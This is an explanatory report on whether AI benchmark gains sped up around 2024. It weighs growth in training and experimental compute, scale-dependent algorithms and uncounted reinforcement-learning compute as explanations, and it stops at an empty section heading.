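# Faster AI capability gains versus faster growth in compute and investment

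## The faster gains to be explained and how growth accounting works

Researchers usually track progress in AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare systems. Scores have risen throughout the era of large language models, and since about 2024 they have risen faster. Over the same years, AI companies bought much more computing hardware, spent more money and hired more researchers. Progress may have sped up because of these larger inputs, because researchers began to get more progress out of each chip and each hour of work, or for both reasons.

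The answer affects forecasts. If the gains depend on ever larger inputs, they should slow once spending or chip supply grows less quickly, but they need not slow if they come from more productive research. Because AI systems now do part of that research, some writers expect self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute (computation and the hardware that performs it).

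In this debate, acceleration means a rise in the rate of capability gain, which appears as a steeper line on a chart of capability against time. Improvement that is fast but no faster than before does not count.

### The break in 2024

A single benchmark rarely covers enough years to reveal a change of pace. An easy test stops separating models once they all score near 100%, and a hard one is no use while they all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks into a capability index, a single score for each model. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

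score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Enough models share benchmarks that the fit can rank two models with no test in common. It uses no dates and no compute figures, so it does not build in any trend over time.

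Epoch AI, the research group that led this work, publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On its arbitrary scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. The top score in September 2026 was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

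To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines met. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast.

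Seventeen points is a small sample for estimating two slopes and the date when one gives way to the other. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to resampled data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analysts also applied criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line version still did better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is decent evidence but well short of decisive.

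Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same thing on their own scale, a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024. But when they tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so a break on this index alone is not convincing evidence of acceleration.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides some support with a different kind of measure. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human completion time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended.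 GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes, and GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

Horizons grow exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm. On that scale, Epoch AI found a break in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster. METR's first paper on the measure had suggested a bigger change, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Both estimates show growth speeding up in roughly the same year, but they differ on how much. There may also have been a later break. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later judged Anthropic's pace to have roughly doubled again after October 2025.

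### Predicting later models

A curve flexible enough to fit past data well can still be useless for prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data not used in the fit. It applied this test to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code.

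They compared eight candidate curves. The first was a single straight line, which means no acceleration. The second allowed the line to bend once, and the third gave reasoning models a separate line. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a barely perceptible bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. They also tried several ways of choosing the data, partly so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

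Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. RL follows pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the curves that bend upward did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Two straight lines imply that the field switched once to a new steady pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it is still speeding up.

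The result also helps explain why the date of the ECI break, April 2024, is weak evidence against reasoning models as its cause, even though it came five months before o1-preview. The earlier analysis used two trend lines that had to meet. If scores actually jumped in September and then rose faster, those lines could approximate the jump only by starting the steeper one too early.

Reasoning itself may still not explain the faster gains. Over the same few months, developers increased their use of RL and let models use more compute on each answer. The split between the two kinds of model coincides with all of these changes, so the fit cannot separate their effects.

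WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not targeted such conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could have missed a real break in the trend.

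The three metrics that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both, and both are easy to train on with RL because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up in the same way. The acceleration to be explained is therefore well supported for checkable technical work and may not extend beyond it.

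### Why capability is getting harder to measure

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task in the suite, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to half. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

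In November, METR addressed the problem with a new suite that has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The fast trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person a working week. However, the human times behind these figures are mostly estimates, because timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

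Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR cannot yet draw a trend line for judgment comparable to its trend line for software, because it has so few tasks of this kind and people grade them.

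These problems weaken the case for acceleration less than they might seem to, because that case depends on the growth rate of time horizons, not their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final figures. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals did METR's harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

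The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. The best models' horizons rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to about 30 in October 2024, so most of their measured growth in that period came in the range where longer tasks were barely harder. Since then, the same growth in horizon has required a larger gain in ability. If Fithian is right, the October 2024 break was probably sharper than it appears in the raw horizons.

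### The accounting rule

Growth accounting, a method from economics, splits the growth of an output into the part due to measured inputs and a remainder called the residual. Economists apply it to national output, with labour and capital as the inputs. For AI, the output is a capability index, and the easiest input to count is training compute, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

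Developers can also raise compute efficiency, which means reaching a given capability with less training compute than before. Many authors call this algorithmic progress or software progress, which is a little misleading because it also includes gains from better data and training techniques. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the March 2025 version scores more than ten points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency, so doubling either one doubles effective compute.

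The remaining step is to connect effective compute to the index. Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a generation the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so efficiency stays fixed while compute varies. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the gain from each unit of log compute, and b reflects the quality of the recipe. A better recipe raises b, which has the same effect as multiplying F by some efficiency factor A. The equation then becomes

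C = k log(A × F) + constant

and, taking the rate of change over time,

slope of the index = k × (growth rate of compute + growth rate of efficiency)

where a growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly multiple.

Compute that quadruples every year adds the same number of points to capability each year, so capability rises in a straight line, however large the absolute amounts of compute become. Rapid growth in compute therefore explains why capability rises quickly, but it cannot by itself explain why capability began to rise more quickly. That requires compute or efficiency to start growing at a faster rate than before.

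Doubling the slope requires much faster growth in compute, efficiency or both. Suppose, in round numbers, that training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. To double the slope, effective compute must grow as much in one year as it used to in two, which is a factor of 12 × 12, or 144. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 4, efficiency has to grow by a factor of 36, doubling about every ten weeks instead of every seven and a half months. If efficiency keeps growing by a factor of 3, compute has to grow by a factor of 48. Alternatively, both could grow by a factor of 12.

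The measured speed-up on the ECI was 1.85 times rather than 2, which in this example lowers the required growth in effective compute from 144 times a year to about 99. Uncertainty about the speed-up changes the requirement far more. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, 1.3 and 3.1, effective compute would have to grow about 25 times and about 2,200 times a year. Efficiency growth is no better known. Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

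The rule treats k as constant, which is a weakness. Some methods may save a larger share of compute in a large training run than in a small one. When developers adopt these scale-dependent innovations, adding compute also raises efficiency, so the two terms in the sum are no longer separate. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but lacked the data to test it.

Analysts calculate efficiency growth as a residual, by subtracting growth in measured compute from total growth, so it includes the effect of anything they failed to measure. For example, using more compute on each answer raises scores without adding to training compute. A large residual could equally reflect better research or an uncounted input.

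Researchers have proposed three explanations for the faster gains. The first is growth in compute, both for training and for experiments. Experimental compute is the compute spent on research runs whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are never released. The second is that developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning and new training data, which the usual figures for training compute largely leave out. The third is that research became more productive, which raised the returns to research, r. This is the growth rate of compute efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs such as staff and experimental compute.

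## The case that growing compute explains the gains

Growth in compute may have raised capability by more than the compute term in the accounting rule shows, because extra compute can also raise compute efficiency. AI companies use part of their compute for experiments that lead to better methods, and some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

### Experiments as the source of better methods

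*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from two trends. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, meaning training and experimental compute together, also grew at a roughly constant rate, nearly the same as the horizon's. The researchers estimated this compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Both sources give dollars, so converting them to FLOP took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them.

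Their model has two equations. The first is the accounting rule again, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of a capability index:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of F + growth of A)

As before, F is training compute and A is compute efficiency. γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The researchers estimate that γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

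The second equation comes from economists' models of how research produces growth:

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises. If E stopped growing, A would still rise for a while, but each rise would enlarge the bottom of the fraction and slow the next one. Efficiency can grow steadily only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires

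growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, when experimental compute is the only research input. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the two equations combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so the researchers infer that γ is constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth does too. Better algorithms still matter in this model, but all algorithmic progress comes from using more compute.

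The model treats experimental compute as the only input to research. In the model, extra researchers, human or AI, therefore add nothing, and software alone cannot cause acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the assumption as plausible and convenient. Their two trends cannot confirm the assumption, because OpenAI's staff also grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year and could have produced some of the same progress.

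An appendix adds staff to the research equation, with a weight of about 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for experimental compute. Halving compute growth while hiring continues then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grew much more slowly than compute. But if labour does have two-thirds of the weight, AI systems that could do researchers' work might greatly raise efficiency without new chips. The compute-only assumption therefore approximates the past fairly well but is a poor basis for predicting the effects of automated research.

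The researchers also tested whether γ is constant by comparing models within a family, as Ho and colleagues did. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same amount of text for small and large models.

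The lines cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they flatten somewhat at the top. Most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, not results on METR's own tasks. The researchers call the result "broadly consistent" with their theory and not decisive. Even a perfect fit would support only the link from compute to capability, and would not show that better algorithms come from experiments.

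### What the model predicts if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues turned the model into a forecast using OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. With a stricter standard of 80% success, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend.

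More distant milestones are delayed longer, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen these delays. When the researchers allowed for it, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

Progress since then has been faster than the trend behind these dates. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 11 hours by December 2026. On METR's newer tasks, however, they can already finish work that takes a person a week. The model may still hold, since compute may also have grown faster than expected, but this progress undermines the premise of a constant growth rate, which the October 2024 break in horizons had already made doubtful. The forum post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations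 so here* also found that a curve fits the horizons much better than a single straight line.

### Methods that save more compute in larger runs

Compute can also raise measured efficiency without any new discovery. The evidence comes from attempts to explain an earlier estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Epoch AI researchers and others, found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months.

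Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is the author's best guess, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to name the inventions behind such a large gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing inventions by replacing the components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time. The model had 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights). A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, while newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. Even the most useful changes, such as a better optimiser (the procedure that updates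 the weights), each less than doubled efficiency.

Multiplying these separate results exaggerates the total. The measured gains from four of the newer components multiply to about 3.5 times, but replacing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33 times. Some components probably work badly in a model designed for others. Adding published estimates for methods the team did not test still left the total below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

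The team then tested whether the gains depended on the size of the training run. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which was standard before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a compressed memory of earlier words, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. The team trained both designs at eight sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of error in predicting text.

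The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, with slightly larger gaps of 7.9 and 29 times.

The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation. A scale-independent innovation that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a large one. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, a scale-independent innovation shifts the whole line sideways, whereas a scale-dependent one makes it steeper.

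The Transformer's advantage grows from 6.3 to 26 over a thirtyfold increase in compute, or by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase. At that rate, it would pass 10,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The paper's first version, which used a more careful fit and added other innovations, put the total gain at 21,400 times at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. Following the older advice wasted little compute in small runs but more as scale grew. The first version of the paper estimates that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale it assigns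 to 2023 and nearly 10 at the scale it assigns to 2025.

The revised paper estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because efficiency gains multiply, the paper calculates each one's share from the logarithm of the total. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that logarithm. The other gains included in the estimate combine to a factor of less than three.

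### How compute growth comes to look like algorithmic progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. Suppose also that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. An analyst who compares each year's models with LSTMs will find an extra tenfold gain in efficiency, or nearly 40% a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm after 2018.

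The accounting rule shows how this happens. If a method's advantage grows in proportion to F^s, where s is some positive number, then efficiency appears to grow at s times the growth rate of compute. The rule becomes

slope of the index = k × (1 + s) × growth rate of compute

This has the same form as the result Whitfill and colleagues derived, with s in place of r. In their model, compute leads to new discoveries, while here it increases the value of old ones. In either case, a yearly rise in efficiency does not show that efficiency would have risen with compute held fixed.

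*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the first version's figures to estimate the size of the effect. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the original switch to Transformers, so progress at that fixed scale would have been much slower after the switch.

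A rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline and amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It does not rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the researchers assume that a mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale.

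### Problems with the reconstruction

The experiments are tiny compared with the training runs they are supposed to explain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the others no more than about 10¹⁸, so reaching 10²³ means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. GPT-4's training run used two orders of magnitude more than that. The advantage might stop growing within that range. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning LSTMs at scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. In the paper's sensitivity checks, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000 times, so its rough agreement with the earlier figure of 22,000 is weak support.

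A comment on Byrnes's post raises a different difficulty based on the 2024 dataset, which includes models from different years with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a statistical analysis should in principle find no algorithmic progress. But compute rose so steadily over time that the effects of compute and time are hard to separate in the data. The scale-dependent explanation therefore remains possible, but testing it directly would require training runs of the same large size using old and new methods.

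The paper treats mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies the gain increased with compute. The estimates differ widely, but they suggest that mixture of experts is a third scale-dependent innovation that the paper missed, which would strengthen the compute explanation.

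Data is a bigger omission, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which shows little of the benefit of training on better material. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

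Recipes and data together improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year in these experiments, roughly half the rate in the 2024 estimate. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a similar 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed. Progress in small runs should be slow if the main gains depend on scale. But Patel and Han also found a large gain from data that requires no growth in compute, at least for small models. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

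They also point out that much research on model design made larger runs possible. Without it, training would have become unstable, run out of memory or taken too long. This complicates the compute explanation, because part of the growth in compute depended on research. Counting all the effects of that growth as purchased input leaves out the research's contribution.

Neither the small experiments nor the historical reconstruction covers post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, does cover it. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025.

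Larger training runs cannot directly explain how later models matched earlier ones with less compute. They could explain some of this indirectly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then benefits from the compute used to train the larger model, which is not counted in its own total.

### Why steady compute growth does not explain the break

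The faster gains since 2024 are the hardest fact for the compute explanation to account for, because in both of its versions steady compute growth produces only steady gains. The two innovations that dominate the reconstruction date from 2017 and 2022, too early to explain the faster gains. The reconstruction stops in 2023, so it can show that earlier estimates of algorithmic progress included the effects of scale, but it provides no direct evidence about what changed afterwards.

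A break could occur without faster compute growth if a new method made capability rise more steeply with compute. If such a method spread in 2024, the same yearly increase in compute would have added more points to the index from then on. The method would explain when the break happened, but the gains that followed would still come from growing compute.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the obvious candidate for a method whose efficiency gain grows with compute. Forethought thinks it probably works better at scale, partly because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward it, and small models stop improving at a lower level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's efficiency gain changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning for reasoning.

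There is also some evidence against this account. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that depend on scale add little when training runs stay the same size, so better data seemed the more likely cause.

Experimental compute could still have grown, since companies can run more experiments without making any released model larger. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, consistent with horizons doubling every seven months. For horizons to grow 40% faster with γ and r unchanged, research compute would have had to grow about 5.3-fold a year. If the same rule holds for the ECI, its 1.85-fold speed-up would have required research compute to grow about ninefold a year.

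## The case that reinforcement learning was an uncounted input

Reinforcement learning, one part of training, grew much faster than ninefold a year. The usual compute figures mostly leave it out, so its effects appear in the residual.

### What reinforcement learning spends compute on

In each round of RL, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the better attempts more likely. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, the number of attempts per question ranges from a few to hundreds. Pretraining uses no compute to generate attempts, because the model learns from text that already exists.

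*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large systematic study of how RL gains grow with compute. In its basic set-up, each batch had 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could include about 12,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). One group of chips generated the attempts while another updated the weights. The update compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, even though attempting them uses compute.

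Analysts estimate pretraining compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A similar estimate for RL requires the number of problems, the number of attempts at each and the length of those attempts, which developers rarely publish. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a growth trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, which could eventually provide the missing data.

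Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the scores he used to show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's own capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. If Anthropic's scale is close to Epoch AI's, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals almost two years of progress at the pace before April 2024.

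According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. But RL training does not directly account for all of those gains, because reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. RL made the longer reasoning useful, but the developer pays for it with every answer.

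### What developers have disclosed

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's launch video for o3, which plotted scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The compute axis had no numbers, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that it showed only RL compute, because an early o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25%, which would be unlikely if the axis counted all training.

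Epoch AI also estimated RL compute for several other models. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it estimated about 460 million tokens by multiplying 90 updates by 64 problems per update, 8 attempts per problem and a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt. The newest figures are for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and come second-hand from a web agency, Digital Applied.

| Model | RL compute | Basis |
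|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | About 10 times o1's | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI interprets it |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | 100,000 GPU-hours, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% of pretraining (6 × 10²³ FLOP) | Estimate from about 2 trillion generated tokens, cited by Epoch AI |
| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of pretraining (about 10²³ FLOP) | Epoch AI's conversion of 140,000 GPU-hours |
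| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% of pretraining | Epoch AI's count of attempts |
| xAI Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | xAI's launch chart, as Ord interprets it |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | More than pretraining, counting all post-training | Cursor's disclosure, reported by Digital Applied |
| Cursor Composer 2.5 | About 85% of the total, counting all of Cursor's own training | DataCamp's estimate, reported by Digital Applied |

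DeepSeek is the most open of the leading developers, yet its two figures differ fivefold. They describe different models, and one is calculated from chip time while the other is calculated from an estimate of tokens. The low figures for Nvidia and Microsoft are misleading for a different reason. Both companies first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's, so they benefited from RL done by other developers.

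Cursor's shares are weak evidence about the largest developers, because it starts from models that other companies pretrained. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further pretraining as well as RL, so the 85% is not all RL.

For Anthropic, only an upper limit on training compute is available. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later clarification specifies that this includes RL. The largest models may have used more, according to a reply to the post. For the others, RL cannot have added a large uncounted amount of compute beyond that limit.

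None of these figures includes the trial runs needed to find out which problems and scoring methods work. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Even a complete count of the compute used for RL on released models would therefore leave out much of the compute used to develop the method.

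### How capability rises with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL gains grow. They fitted the model's pass rate on mathematics problems kept out of training with the curve

pass rate = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) / (1 + (M/X)ⁿ)

where X is RL compute, P₀ is the pass rate at the start and P₁ is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute that achieves half the total gain, and n sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second.

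The fraction in this formula is the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues used to turn capability into benchmark scores, with n log X in place of capability. A pass rate that levels off near 100% is therefore compatible with capability that keeps rising by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in RL compute. A ceiling well below 100%, such as the 61% ceiling of the study's best recipe, suggests that the gains do run out.

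Ceilings can change, however. Higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised one from 52% to 61%, and longer reasoning also helped. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A better pretrained model thus gets more out of the same RL, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from pretraining and how much from RL.

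Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL gains that continued over thousands of updates, with scores rising in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. The base model had no prior exposure to written-out reasoning, so the gains did not come from copying another reasoning model. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small agents to play two games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, but an Elo rating, like those used in chess, rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute. The researchers doubt, though, that such laws hold in every RL environment.

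Steady gains can still require very large increases in compute. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, each covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. Using 100 times as much compute on each answer raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much on RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

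Ord then estimated how much RL it would take to match the gain from each step between GPT-1 and GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching such a step takes 1,000 times as much compute per answer, which by Ord's rule corresponds to a millionfold increase in RL compute. He suggests that RL is so inefficient because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score, which provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting the next token.

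Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin. Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The slope also depends on the algorithm, and the best recipe in Khatri's study had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so efficiency has probably improved since o3.

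Epoch AI also expects long answers to become cheaper. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to current methods, though no public data support a better figure for the largest models.

### Why the boost might happen only once

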